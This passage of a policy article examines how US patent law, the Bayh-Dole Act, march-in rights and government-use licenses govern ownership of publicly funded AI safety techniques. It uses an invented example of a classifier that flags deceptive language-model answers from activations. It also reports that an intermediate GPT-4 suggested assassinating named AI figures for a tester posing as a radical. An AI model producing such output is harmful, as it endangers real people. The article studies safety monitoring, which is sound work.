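# Patent rights, secrecy orders and licensing of government-funded AI safety techniques

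## Patents, trade secrets and publicly funded safety research

A safety technique is a method for making an AI system behave as intended, or for detecting when it does not. Examples include training procedures, monitors and tests. Governments fund some of the research behind these techniques, largely through grants to universities and nonprofits. In the United States, ordinary patent law and two additional statutes mainly determine who owns a technique developed with a grant, who may use it and whether the inventors may publish it. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets universities, nonprofits and companies keep title to what they invent with public research money, on conditions. The Invention Secrecy Act lets the government withhold a patent and forbid disclosure of the invention.

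### What a patent gives and costs

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually for 20 years from the filing date. It does not give the owner the right to use the invention, which may build on an earlier method that someone else has patented. In that case, the owner needs the other patent holder's permission.

The claims, the numbered sentences at the end of a patent, determine what its owner can forbid. A rival infringes only by doing everything listed in at least one claim. The drafter therefore risks making a claim too narrow to stop rivals or too broad to be granted. A claim on reading one particular layer of a neural network might leave rivals free to read a different layer, while a claim on detecting deception from anything inside a model would cover nearly the whole field and an examiner would probably reject it.

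In return, the inventor must describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to carry it out. The patent office normally publishes the application 18 months after filing, often before an examiner has made any decision, though an applicant who files only in the United States can ask the office to delay publication until it grants the patent. The owner must also pay to keep the patent in force. *Who owns artificial intelligence?* (Calvin and Leung, 2020) lists the fees for a large US owner at the time as $1,600 after three and a half years, $3,600 after seven and a half and $7,400 after eleven and a half, or $12,600 in all. The smallest applicants paid about a quarter of that. The office has since raised its fees, but for a single patent they are still small compared with the cost of lawyers.

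A patent also applies only in the country that grants it. Inventors have to apply in every country where they want protection, and each country decides for itself, though the World Intellectual Property Organization helps them file in several at once. A US patent can't be enforced in China, but it counts there as "prior art", earlier knowledge that prevents anyone else from patenting the same thing. So a university that files only at home publishes a working description that developers abroad can read and, in their own countries, use for free.

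### Copyright and trade secrets

Copyright protects code as written. It arises automatically and lasts far longer than a patent, but it does not cover the method that the code carries out. A rival who reads the research paper and writes a new program infringes no copyright. Open-source licenses permit copying of the code, and some, such as Apache 2.0, also license the contributors' patents, but others have no express patent terms. A university could in principle release its code publicly and still hold a patent on what the code does.

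A trade secret is valuable information that the law protects only as long as its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. It requires no application and has no fixed term. The holder can sue an employee or anyone else who steals the secret, but not a competitor who develops the same thing independently. A patent owner can sue that competitor, which is the main legal advantage of patenting over secrecy. Publication permanently ends a trade secret, so secrecy suits academics poorly, because their careers depend on publishing. It is much easier for AI companies, which run most of their methods on their own servers.

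In practice, companies combine all of these approaches. Calvin and Leung found that large developers accumulated AI patents while freely sharing code and research. The patents were mostly for defense, because a firm with a large portfolio can answer a lawsuit with a countersuit. One of Google's patent lawyers called this standoff "mutually assured destruction". Sharing attracted researchers and customers. In 2014, Google, Amazon and Facebook urged the US Supreme Court to make abstract software patents harder to get, but they kept filing patent applications. This account draws on public filings and statements, and Calvin and Leung did not investigate trade secrets because information on them is hard to obtain. It also dates from early 2020, when the leading laboratories published more of their methods than they do now.

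### Who pays for safety research

In Britain the main grant fund is the Alignment Project, run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Its first round drew more than 800 applications and supported 60 projects from a £27 million fund, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Single grants ran from £50,000 to £1 million. A second round was due in the summer of 2026, but applications have closed, and in *The Alignment Project* the institute now describes a similar program this year as unlikely. It expects to offer other academic grants. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute an additional £120 million in October, but that sum covers testing, in-house research and technical standards, so it is unclear how much will reach outside researchers.

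The US National Science Foundation (NSF) spends over $700 million a year on AI research of all kinds, including safety, according to its *Super Intelligence*. NSF and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, also run a narrower program called AI Forge. It pays university teams to work for up to a year on interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model), control (keeping AI agents within authorized bounds) and robustness against attack. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a June notice to universities, put projects at $750,000 to $3 million or higher, with several awards a year. The first cycle then capped budgets at $1.5 million, according to *About AI Forge*, by GovSignals, the contractor that operates the program's website. By August, 129 institutions were taking part, but no project had started. A second cycle has since added a fourth theme, AI assurance, which includes checking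 scientific results from systems that exceed human expertise. With several awards a year, AI Forge probably spends millions of dollars annually, far less than hundreds of millions.

Companies have been involved in both programs from the start. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, about a fifth, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also backers. The project also offers its researchers a route to private investors who want to bring alignment work to market, and such investors often ask for exclusive rights. Eight frontier AI companies attended the January workshop from which DARPA (2026) drew its list of research challenges. Companies also belong to the forum that will identify, fund and manage the projects under DARPA's *AI Forge* plan. DARPA wants the results shared among the forum's participants, preferably under open-source licenses, and asked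 universities that could not accept a shared arrangement not to respond. This request suggests that not everyone agrees on who should own the results.

### Why ownership matters more here than for most inventions

If a patent owner charges too much for a safety technique, a developer may go without it, and much of the added risk then falls on people who had no part in the negotiation. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) describe a related danger, which they call the "dangerous valley", in *Safeguarding the safeguards*. Because a developer bears only part of the harm its system might do, it may release a system that is safe enough to make business sense but too unsafe to be good for society. Guest and colleagues were not writing about patents, but a license fee also weakens the developer's incentive to add a safeguard, since it raises the cost of a measure whose benefits go largely to others.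 A refusal to license removes the option altogether.

A patent runs for 20 years, while AI Forge gives its teams 12 months and expects to call for new proposals about every six months. The UK AI Security Institute warns that methods that work on today's models may not work on future ones. A rival that spends two years negotiating a license for a deception monitor could find that the monitor no longer works on its models.

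These are all reasons to spread safety techniques widely and fast. The main reason for caution is capabilities spillover, the use of safety research to make AI systems more powerful rather than safer. Guest and colleagues point out that a system which does what its developer intends is also more useful, and that the same technique often both reduces risk and adds usefulness. Their example is GPT-4, which OpenAI first trained on human feedback to be as helpful as possible, and only then trained to refuse harmful requests. An outside tester who used the intermediate version reported that it tried to satisfy any request. When the tester posed as an anti-AI radical, it suggested assassinating leading figures in the field, by name. Nobody suggests that OpenAI meant to release that version, but it shows that one training method can serve helpfulness and harmlessness separately, so a person who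 obtains the method need not use it for both.

Guest and colleagues trace several routes from safety work to faster progress in capabilities. Safety work can make AI systems more useful, and those systems can speed up AI research. Safety researchers may accidentally discover insights that improve performance, someone may deliberately divert resources meant for safety, and visible success may draw more people into building powerful systems. Their proposed remedies include sharing some dual-use findings only with groups that work on reducing risk, perhaps through national AI safety institutes. They argue mostly from reasoning and examples and do not measure the size of the spillover, but they expect that funders can contain it well enough for alignment work to be very beneficial overall. Still, anyone who takes the concern seriously has a reason to want some control over who gets a technique,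 and a patent or secrecy can provide it.

Their paper also bears on what public money should fund. Companies already have strong reasons to make their systems more useful, so a public funder adds most by paying for risk reduction that companies would neglect. A company's eagerness to buy exclusive rights may therefore suggest that public funding was unnecessary, because the technique has commercial value and the company would have paid for the work anyway. But it may mean only that the technique needs expensive engineering before anyone can use it, and that the company will not pay for that engineering if its rivals get the result for free. Much of the disagreement over ownership is about which case is more common.

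### An invented example

The following case is invented but plausible. A team at a US university holds a federal grant to study deception in language models, and an AI company pays part of the cost. The team has a model answer thousands of questions, sometimes honestly and sometimes under instructions to mislead, and records the model's activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes between question and answer. The team then trains a small classifier to tell the two sets of recordings apart. The classifier scores the activations behind each new answer, and the system flags the answer as possibly deceptive if the score passes a threshold. The method works well enough that people outside the university want it.

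The company asks for an exclusive license, which would let it use the method and keep others from using it. Its rivals want to use the method in their own models. The agency that made the grant worries about foreign developers using it. The graduate students want to publish.

The university could apply to patent the method, and copyright already covers the team's code. The labeled recordings and the exact threshold could remain trade secrets if the team leaves them out of its paper, and a rival with only the paper might need months to reproduce them. The technique also carries a spillover risk, because engineers could adapt it to find the activations that go with mistaken answers and use them to build a more capable model.

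Six policies are available for a case like this. The university can own the patent and license it on terms it chooses, including exclusive ones, which is roughly the default under Bayh-Dole. The agency can instead rely on the government's reserved legal rights, which are a paid-up license for the government's own use and, in some circumstances, the power to require licenses for others. If officials think disclosure would harm national security, the government can impose a secrecy order on the patent application. The university can also patent the method to keep it open, offering every developer a free license and enforcing the patent only against those who try to shut others out of the field. Or it can license the patent only to developers who accept limits on how they use the method. Finally, the team can publish the full method without filing for a patent, which lets anyone use it and keeps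 others from patenting it later.

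## The case for letting grantees own and license their inventions

Under the Bayh-Dole Act (sections 200 to 212 of title 35 of the US Code), a university that invents something with federal research money can keep title to it if it reports the invention on time and accepts several conditions. The Act's defenders argue mainly that companies will not pay to develop an invention that their competitors can copy. A university can lose control of a safety technique by missing a deadline or using the wrong words in an employment form.

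### Which inventions the Act covers

The Act applies to a "subject invention", which is any invention of the grantee conceived or first actually reduced to practice in work under a federal funding agreement. Conceiving an invention means forming a definite and complete idea of it, and reducing it to practice means building it or carrying it out and finding that it works. If the team in the hypothetical example thought of its deception monitor before the grant began but first got it working on the grant, the monitor is still a subject invention.

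The Act also covers research that the government funds only in part, so it applies to the monitor despite the AI company's contribution. It would not cover a separate project that the company alone paid for, even on a closely related topic, as long as nobody conceived the invention or first made it work on the federal project. Where the invention originated can be hard to prove years later if the same students worked on both projects.

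### The deadlines

Agencies put a standard patent clause into their grants (section 401.14 of title 37 of the Code of Federal Regulations). The first deadline runs from the date the inventors tell the university's patent staff about the invention in writing. Suppose a graduate student does this on March 1, 2027, and the university uses all the time it has. The dates depend heavily on whether the team publishes.

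| Step | Time allowed | If the team does not publish | If it posts a paper on June 1, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the invention to the agency | Two months after the inventors' written notice | May 1, 2027 | May 1, 2027 |
| Elect to keep title | Two years after the report; the agency can shorten this after a publication | May 1, 2029 | As early as April 2, 2028 |
| File a first US patent application | One year after electing title, or within a year of publication if that is sooner | May 1, 2030 | June 1, 2028 |

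The dates in the last column come from US patent law, which gives inventors one year to file after they publish their work. European patent law has no general grace period, so the university would lose its chance of a European patent on the day the paper appeared. A university that wants foreign rights therefore files before the paper appears, often with a provisional application, a cheap placeholder that secures a filing date. If it filed one on May 25, 2027, the clause would give it ten months, until March 25, 2028, to file the full US application and any foreign ones. A US patent from that application would last until March 2048.

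AI researchers tend to post papers as soon as they finish them, and many never think of telling the patent staff. Under the clause, employees must report inventions promptly, but the two-month deadline starts only when they do, while the one-year grace period runs from publication. If the student first mentioned the monitor eleven months after posting the paper, the university would have about a month to decide whether to patent it.

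### Missed deadlines and declined title

A university that reports late, or forgets to elect title, still owns the invention until the agency demands title in writing. Before 2018, the agency had to do so within 60 days of learning about the lapse. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the regulations, then removed the limit, so a university can now lose its patent over an old mistake, even after a company has built a product under the license.

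Agencies rarely take title this way, but they can. In *Campbell Plastics v. Brownlee* (2004), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, let the Army take title to an invention from a small company working on protective masks. The company had scattered technical details through its progress reports but never disclosed the invention on the form its contract required. In 2025 the Commerce Department accused Harvard of late disclosure and other lapses (Zhang, 2025, *Commerce Moves to Take Cut of Research Patents*).

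The university can also decline title. The agency may then take title and file its own application if there is still time, so the invention does not automatically become free for everyone. If the agency does not want the invention, it can let the inventors keep it. When the government takes title, the university normally keeps a free, nonexclusive license, unless it failed to report the invention on time.

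### The conditions on ownership

A university must accept the government's own license and its march-in rights, and must also share royalties with the inventors. The Act sets no percentage, so each institution chooses a formula. WARF, the patent foundation of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, changed its formula in July 2026 to spread the university's share across more labs and departments. The university must use whatever remains after expenses and payments to inventors for research or education.

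The university must also give small businesses preference when it licenses an invention. Joseph Allen, who worked on the bill as a Senate aide and now directs the Bayh-Dole Coalition, which campaigns for the Act, told Reason (2025) that universities typically charge a 2% royalty on a life-science invention. Safety techniques have no comparable going rate.

Section 204 adds a preference for American industry. Anyone who receives an exclusive right to use or sell the invention in the United States must agree to manufacture the resulting products substantially there. The agency can waive this if the university has tried and failed to find such a licensee, or if domestic manufacture is not commercially feasible. Congress had physical goods in mind, and it is unclear whether manufacturing a deception monitor would mean writing the code, training the classifier or running it on a server. Section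 204 does not apply to nonexclusive licenses, so a university can avoid the question by granting only nonexclusive licenses to the monitor.

### *Stanford v. Roche*

The Act describes the grantee as "retaining" title, and many universities once assumed that federal funding automatically gave them their researchers' inventions. The Supreme Court rejected that assumption in *Stanford v. Roche* (2011).

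The case began with Mark Holodniy, who joined Stanford as a research fellow in 1988 and signed a form saying he would "agree to assign" his inventions to the university. His supervisor then arranged for him to learn a new technique for copying DNA at Cetus, a small biotechnology company. Cetus had him sign a visitor's agreement saying he "will assign and do hereby assign" to the company whatever he invented as a result of his access to Cetus. Over about nine months there, he worked out a way to measure the amount of HIV in a patient's blood. Back at Stanford, he and colleagues tested the method, partly with federal money, and the university obtained three patents. Roche, which had bought this part of Cetus's business, sold HIV test kits based on the method, and Stanford sued Roche.

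Stanford lost, although Holodniy had signed its form first. The Federal Circuit read "agree to assign" as a promise to hand over inventions later, and "do hereby assign" as a transfer that took effect as soon as the invention existed. Roche was therefore a co-owner, and Stanford could not sue it for infringement. The Supreme Court held, by seven votes to two, that the Bayh-Dole Act did not change this. An invention belongs first to the inventor, and the Act allocates rights between the government and a grantee only after the grantee has obtained title from the inventor.

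Universities responded by rewriting their employment documents, according to the National Academies' *Optimizing the Nation's Investment in Academic Research* (2016). Since 2018 the standard clause has also required grantees to obtain written agreements from their technical employees promising to assign subject inventions. However, the rule covers only employees, so a visiting scholar or an unpaid student may have signed nothing. It also doesn't require the words "hereby assign", so a university that copies its phrasing could repeat Stanford's mistake.

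This is a practical problem for safety researchers, many of whom intern or work part-time at AI companies or depend on them for access to unreleased models. Suppose the graduate student in the example spent the previous summer at the AI company, thought of the monitor there, and had signed an agreement like the one at Cetus. Unless the student had already made a present assignment to the university, the company would probably own the student's share of the invention. Under US law, each co-owner of a patent can use and license it without asking or paying the others, but all of them normally have to join a lawsuit to enforce it. The company would therefore need no license from the university, and the university could not promise anyone else exclusivity. The government's rights under the Act probably wouldn't cover the student's share either, since it never belonged to the grantee.

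Preventing a dispute like this is much cheaper than settling it. Before a researcher signs a visitor, internship or model-access agreement, the university's lawyers can ask the company to exclude federally funded work from the assignment.

### When the default does not apply

The funding agency can restrict or remove the grantee's right to title if it finds that "exceptional circumstances" make this a better way to meet the Act's goals. It must justify the finding in writing and send it to the Commerce Department, and it may change the standard clause only as far as the circumstances require. The grantee can appeal. In 2021 the Energy Department made such a finding for most of its science and energy programs, and it now requires domestic manufacture even from licensees that section 204 does not cover.

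An agency that funds safety research could use the same power to require nonexclusive licensing. The Act's stated goals include free competition "without unduly encumbering future research and discovery", so officials could reasonably argue that one developer should not control a basic monitoring method. But they would have to argue this before the award, when nobody knows what the project will produce.

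Older statutes also give the government title to inventions by the Energy Department's large corporate contractors unless the department waives it, and the Act lets the department withhold title at facilities devoted mainly to naval propulsion or nuclear weapons. According to the Bayh-Dole Coalition (2026), the department's nuclear energy policy bars grantees from patenting certain inventions and has them publish the inventions instead. The Coalition objects that foreign rivals can then read what they publish.

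Congress wrote the Act for small businesses and nonprofits, but presidential orders in the 1980s extended similar treatment to large companies where no other statute forbids it. A major AI developer with a federal research contract would usually keep its inventions too, with no duty to share royalties or spend them on research. Section 212 prevents agencies from claiming any rights in inventions made under fellowships and other awards made primarily for educational purposes. A student who lives on such a fellowship but works on a professor's federal grant may still produce a subject invention under that grant.

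Finally, the Act covers only contracts, grants and cooperative agreements. Congress has let many agencies use "other transactions", agreements in which the agency and the recipient negotiate patent rights from scratch. Thomas Woodson notes in *Is It Time to Say Bye-Bye to Bayh-Dole?* (Issues in Science and Technology) that some agencies are using them more often, citing NSF's X-Labs, which fund independent research organizations. An agency that wants every developer to have a safety technique can make this a term of the agreement, without a finding of exceptional circumstances.

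### The defenders' argument

Allen and his allies start from the premise that a research result is far from a working product. The Council for Innovation Promotion, a pro-patent coalition chaired by two former heads of the US patent office, argues in C4IP (2025) that most federally funded inventions are too immature to sell when they leave the laboratory. A company may spend years developing one and fail. If it succeeds without a patent, competitors can copy the product without having paid for the failures. On this view, a license is worth the risk only when the university holds firm title and can promise to keep others from using the invention.

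In *I helped invent the smartphone camera* (2026), Eric Fossum describes leading the team at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory that developed the image sensor now found in most phones. The California Institute of Technology, which runs the laboratory, owned the patents under the Act and gave Fossum's startup an exclusive license. The license helped attract investors, whose money the startup used to refine the sensor and win over electronics companies that were used to a different technology. Drugs are a more extreme case. CSIS's *Universities, Patents, and the Future of U.S. Competitiveness* estimates that a promising compound costs billions of dollars and takes over a decade to develop, with less than a 14% chance of passing clinical trials.

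The defenders also prefer to leave licensing decisions to universities, which know their own inventions and can look for suitable partners. A federal agency would have to manage thousands of licenses in fields it may not understand. The Coalition says other countries have tried leaving commercialization to individual scientists, with much less success.

Supporters of the Bayh-Dole Act often cite the fact that companies had licensed fewer than 5% of the roughly 28,000 patents the government owned by 1980. According to C4IP, licensing under the Act has added $1 trillion to US economic output since 1996 and helped launch more than 19,000 startups. These figures are weaker evidence for the Act than they appear. The legal scholar Rebecca Eisenberg pointed out in the 1990s that many of the 28,000 patents came from defense contractors that had chosen not to keep title, presumably because they saw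 little commercial value in the inventions. The later figures count activity connected with university licenses, some of which would have happened under other rules.

According to ScienceBlog's *New report examines university management of intellectual property*, a National Research Council committee judged the Act more effective than the previous system at getting research to the public, though in need of improvement. That is decent support for the claim that universities manage inventions better than the federal government did, but weaker support for Fossum's claim that none of this commercial success could happen without the Act.

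### Does the argument fit safety techniques?

The image sensor needed investors because somebody had to turn it into a manufactured product. The deception monitor in the example needs much less investment. An AI developer that wants it already has the model, the computers and the engineers, and training a small classifier costs little compared with training the model. The developer also benefits from catching its own model's deceptions whether or not its rivals do the same. An exclusive license would therefore lead to little extra development, and developers excluded by it would have to run their models without the monitor or find another one.

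*Publish, Patent, or Perish* (Shah, 2025), an undergraduate thesis based partly on expert interviews, argues that patents add less protection at the training stage of generative AI because the cost of training large models already keeps competitors away. It concludes that universities often gain from routes other than patenting, such as partnerships with industry.

Defenders would reply that the Act doesn't require anyone to grant an exclusive license. C4IP describes licenses with terms suited to each deal, and a university could offer the monitor to every developer for a small fee or none. Some safety techniques also need investors. A startup that sells monitoring to hospitals and banks has to make the tool work on many companies' models, update it whenever those models change, and support its customers. A frontier laboratory has little reason to pay for that. The startup might need an exclusive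 license to raise money, and the university could limit that license to the startup's market while leaving developers free to use the method on their own models.

The reply is correct about the law, but it leaves the choice to a university licensing office that has costs to cover. The National Academies found that universities rarely recover the costs of technology transfer from licensing income. A company that wants an exclusive license can offer to cover the patent costs and pay something on top, whereas a free license for every developer brings in nothing. The Act allows free licensing, which would best spread a safety technique, but gives the university no financial reason to choose it.

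C4IP also warns that if private firms abandon unprotected inventions, state-backed firms in China will develop them. That may be a serious worry for products that need factories, but it is a poor argument for patenting the monitor, because a US patent has no force in China.

### Proposals to take a share of the revenue

The current challenge to the Act comes from officials who think taxpayers get too little in return. In September 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, proposed that the government receive half the profit from university patents it paid for. The Washington Times (2025) quoted him comparing the government to a business partner who puts up all the money. NIST then issued a funding solicitation under which recipients may have to pay royalties or share revenue with the Commerce Department. By February 2026 the department was reportedly discussing a claim on up to half of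 universities' licensing revenue but had made no formal proposal, according to *New proposal would tax, stifle US innovation* (Dixon, 2026).

The Senate passed a version of the Bayh-Dole Act with a clause that would have recovered some of the government's money from successful inventions, but Congress dropped the clause before the final vote. Zhang reports that, according to the Bayh-Dole Coalition, federal agencies had concluded the clause would deter licensing. Stephen Ezell of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, calculates that the government already collects 20 times as much in taxes from university research parks as it would from taking half of all university royalties. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) argues that a government share of revenue would slow growth enough to reduce total tax receipts.

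Ezell's comparison shows that the sums at stake are small, but not that the government would lose money, because it would still collect those taxes unless the revenue share drove companies away. Lutnick's claim that the money would pay for Social Security is much less accurate, since universities earn a few billion dollars a year from licensing and he was speaking of deficits of $2 trillion.

Woodson's article in Issues in Science and Technology proposes a gentler version. Companies would pay nothing until they had recovered their costs, then perhaps 5% to 10% of net profits until they had repaid some multiple of the public investment. The largest successes, for example companies with over $500 million in annual revenue, would pay around 20% of profits. This protects startups, but it fits safety techniques badly. The leading AI developers are far above that threshold, and nobody could say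 how much of their profit came from a deception monitor. A developer might well avoid a federally funded method rather than argue about how much it owed. Either version would also give the government a financial interest in charging for techniques that it might otherwise want to give away.

### Running federal research like a venture fund

The White House's *Science* (2026), a July report on research policy, criticizes a "passive model" in which the government funded universities, protected intellectual property and trusted that technological strength would follow. It recommends that agencies build their grant portfolios the way investment funds do, with deliberate bets and a mix of risks. This advice is about choosing projects, so an agency could follow it and still leave every patent with the grantee. Allen replied in the Bayh-Dole Coalition's *The Bayh-Dole Bulletin* that the "passive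 model" does not describe the Bayh-Dole system, in which startups and small companies have turned public research into new products and industries.

Fossum describes two proposals that go further. One, from an official on loan to a federal research agency, would abandon the Bayh-Dole framework. The other would give one agency a larger role in licensing the inventions it funds. Fossum names neither agency. The second may be NSF, since the Bayh-Dole Coalition filed comments on NSF's draft award guidance in August (*Bayh Dole Coalition Comments on NSF PAPPG Proposed Revisions*, 2026). If so, the change would affect a main funder of academic AI safety research. In October, *Abandoning Bayh-Dole Endangers U.S. Innovation* (Allen, 2026) called managing federal research like a government venture fund a "profoundly bad idea".

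The White House budget office is separately rewriting the general rules for federal grants. Ritti (2026), in *OMB grant reforms put commercialization pipeline at risk, stakeholders warn*, reports that the draft does not change the Act but that universities and trade groups expect it to make licensing less certain. The Coalition objects, among other things, that agencies would gain broad power to cancel grants. A company considering a license would then have to weigh the risk that the research behind it will end.

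### The Texas A&M ruling

A 2026 Federal Circuit decision exposed a different weakness. The court held that Texas A&M University's patent license to a startup was still in force after the startup had failed and become a patent assertion entity, a firm that makes its money by demanding fees or suing over patents. In Law360's *Universities May Want To Put NPE Clauses In IP Licenses*, attorneys said that universities will now have to decide early how they want their patents used.

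The same could easily happen to a safety startup. The patent will probably outlast the tool it covers, and may be the only thing of value left when the company fails. A company with an exclusive license to the deception monitor could then demand money from developers who built similar monitors themselves, even though it had stopped making the investment that justified exclusivity. The university can guard against this with a term that ends the license if the company stops developing the product, or one that bars it from suing developers over monitors they run on their own models. The university needs to negotiate these terms before it signs, because a failing company will have little reason to accept them later.

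## The case for using the government's own rights

If a university signs a bad license for a safety technique, the agency that funded the research can still act under the Bayh-Dole Act. The Act gives the government a free license to use the invention for its own purposes. It also lets the funding agency require the owner to license the invention to others, a power known as march-in. People who want agencies to use these rights argue that taxpayers have already paid for the research and that the university accepted both conditions when it took the money. The university keeps its patent, the agency steps in only when a particular license causes trouble, and Congress would not have to pass a new law.

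The government can rely on its free license, but only for its own needs. March-in proceedings could open a technique to every developer, though no agency is known to have completed one.

### The government-use license

Section 202(c)(4) of the Act requires the license. Agencies include it in each grant through the standard patent clause in *Rights to Inventions Made by Nonprofit Organizations and Small Business Firms*, part of the Code of Federal Regulations. The license is paid-up, so the government owes no royalties, and irrevocable, so neither the university nor a later owner of the patent can cancel it. The government may practice the invention anywhere in the world or have someone else practice it "for or on behalf of the United States".

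Suppose the university in the invented example has patented its deception monitor. A federal laboratory that tests commercial models could run the monitor on all of them without asking the university, and so could a company the laboratory hired to do the testing. If the Defense Department bought a language model and wanted the monitor built in, the supplier could include it in that product. An exclusive license to someone else wouldn't prevent any of these uses, because the university can't give away a right the government already has.

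The same supplier needs the university's permission once it sells the model to the public, because it is then running the monitor for its own business, even if the monitor makes its customers safer. The government's license is also nontransferable, so an agency can't solve the problem by giving its rights to every AI developer.

When an agency makes the award, it can widen the license slightly if it finds this to be in the national interest. It can add a right to sublicense foreign governments and international organizations under treaties or agreements that it lists in the grant. Listing a suitable agreement with Britain, for example, could let the UK AI Security Institute use the monitor too. The agency needs to list any such existing agreement at the time of the award, because the added right does not cover those it leaves out.

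### Using a patent without permission

The government can also use patented inventions it did not fund. Under section 1498 of title 28 of the US Code, an owner whose patent the government uses without permission can't get a court order to stop it. *Patent Suit Over NASA's Mars Helicopter Blocked by Government Contractor Immunity* (Crouch, 2026) explains that the owner can only sue the United States in the Court of Federal Claims, where the sole remedy is a reasonable royalty. If the AI company had invented the monitor entirely with its own money, the federal laboratory could still use it, but taxpayers would have to pay the royalty. If the invention was made with a federal grant, the government-use license lets the laboratory use it without paying one.

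Section 1498 also protects contractors when they work for the government and with its authorization or consent. Paul and David Arlton sued AeroVironment over the small helicopter it developed for NASA's Mars mission, and in February 2026 the Federal Circuit ruled for the company. The protection can even extend to marketing very similar technology commercially, according to Knobbe Martens' *Scope of Government Contractor Immunity From Patent Infringement Further Defined* (2026). However, the decision is nonprecedential, and promoting work done for NASA is very different from selling a chatbot to millions of people.

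Two older cases show the limits of "for the government." In 2009 the Federal Circuit applied section 1498 to Federal Reserve Banks that used a patented method to catch altered Treasury checks. In 1992 the U.S. Claims Court held that the section did not cover health care providers merely because federal programs had reimbursed them for treatment with a patented device. Federal subsidies alone therefore do not mean that an AI developer is running its safety checks for the government.

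A legal duty may be enough, however. In *IRIS v. Japan Airlines* (2014), a patent owner sued an airline over how it examined electronic passports. Federal law required the airline to examine them, and the Federal Circuit held that the airline was acting for the government and with its consent, so the owner could sue only the United States. If Congress required AI developers to run one particular deception monitor, they could make the airline's argument. If that monitor was federally funded, the government might owe the patent owner nothing, but this depends on whether its license reaches as far as section 1498, which appears to be unsettled. This could open a technique faster than march-in, but only if the law leaves developers no other choice. Under a general duty to monitor for deception, they could pick an unpatented method, so they could not argue that the law forced them to infringe.

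A pending vaccine case may clarify how section 1498 applies to research tools. A patent owner alleges that Moderna used its fluorescent protein in a laboratory test while developing a COVID-19 vaccine under a federal contract. The Court of Federal Claims has let the owner's suit against the government proceed, according to Akin's *Warp Speed to Two Forums* (2026). The court ruled only on jurisdiction and on whether the owner had adequately alleged the government's involvement. If the owner wins, a company that builds a model under a federal contract will have a better argument that section 1498 covers the monitors it uses in development, even if the public later uses the model.

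The state secrets privilege can also defeat an owner's claim for compensation. It lets the government withhold evidence whose disclosure would harm national security, and a court may dismiss a case that it can't try fairly without that evidence. Law360's *Gov't Defeats IP Case By Invoking State Secrets Privilege* reports that the government used the privilege in a 2026 case to defeat claims that it had infringed a patent and a copyright on object-based identification software. The owner of a deception monitor could face the same result if an intelligence agency used the monitor on classified models. The risk hardly matters for a subject invention, since the government owes no royalty anyway, but it matters to a company deciding whether to show an agency a privately funded technique.

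### The RSA patent

The closest precedent for a patented safety technique is RSA, an encryption method that Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised at MIT in 1977 with support from the National Science Foundation and the Navy. It lets two people who have never met exchange secret messages and lets a recipient check who signed a document. MIT obtained the US patent in 1983 and licensed it exclusively to RSA Data Security, which the inventors had founded. The invention predated the Bayh-Dole Act, but the government had reserved similar rights, so federal agencies could use the method for free. Most American companies had to pay until September 2000, when the license holder released the method to the public two weeks before the patent expired.

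Large software companies bought licenses, and RSA became part of ordinary web browsers. People who wanted to give encryption away had more trouble. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, without a license for RSA. The company objected, and the dispute lasted until 1994, when MIT distributed a version built on code that the company allowed for noncommercial use. People in most other countries could use RSA freely because the inventors had published it before MIT filed, which ruled out patents there.

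The government had a free license to use RSA, but its agencies still had a reason to avoid it. When an agency signs a document digitally, the citizen or company that receives it has to be able to check the signature, and private software that checked RSA signatures needed a license. In 1991 NIST proposed a different method as the federal standard for digital signatures and said that it wanted one the public could use without royalties.

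A deception monitor, by contrast, works for one developer whether or not anyone else has it, so the government would get the full benefit from using it on its own models. But under a license like the one in the RSA case, one firm would decide which private developers could use the method and at what price, as one firm did for American software companies in the 1990s.

### The grounds for march-in

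March-in is the only power in the Act that can reach those private developers. The agency can order the university, or a company to which the university has given an exclusive license, to license a "responsible applicant" on reasonable terms. If they refuse, the agency can grant the license itself. Reasonable terms may include a royalty, so march-in does not necessarily make an invention free. The agency must find that action is necessary on one of four grounds, which appear in section 203, under *March-in rights* in the U.S. Code:

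- **Practical application.** The owner has not taken effective steps to put the invention to practical use in a given field, or is not expected to take them within a reasonable time.
- **Health or safety.** There are health or safety needs that the owner and its licensees do not reasonably satisfy.
- **Public use.** Federal regulations set requirements for public use of the invention, and the owner and its licensees do not reasonably meet them.
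- **American industry.** An exclusive licensee has broken its promise to manufacture in the United States, or the owner never obtained the promise and the agency never waived it.

Only the agency that funded the invention can march in. Other developers can ask it to, but section 203 gives them no right to appeal if it refuses. Under that section, only the university, the inventor, a later owner or an exclusive licensee can appeal a decision to march in.

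The procedure favors them too. Under *Exercise of march-in rights* in the Code of Federal Regulations, the agency must first write to the university, ask for an informal consultation and try to understand the problem. To go further, it must send a formal notice that gives the facts behind the proposed action and names the fields of use in which it may require licensing. The university and its licensee can object. If they raise a genuine dispute about the facts, an official must investigate, and the university should have the chance to appear with a lawyer, call witnesses and question the agency's witnesses. Any part of the hearing about how the owner and its licensees use the invention is closed to the public, including the companies that hope to get a license.

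The head of the agency or a deputy then decides. After an investigation, the decision is due within 90 days after fact-finding or oral argument ends, whichever is later. If the agency misses the deadline, the proceeding ends and the agency can't march in again on the same facts. If it decides to march in, the losing side has 60 days to petition the Court of Federal Claims.

Under the statute, a march-in decision must wait for appeals to finish only if it rests on practical application or public use. Congress evidently wanted decisions based on health, safety or domestic manufacturing to take effect at once. But the regulation suspends every decision against the owner until appeals finish, whatever the ground. NIST wrote the regulation and could bring it into line with the statute. That change would make march-in far more useful for urgent safety problems.

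### The petitions that failed

Nearly all march-in petitions have concerned medicine, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research, has rejected every one it received.

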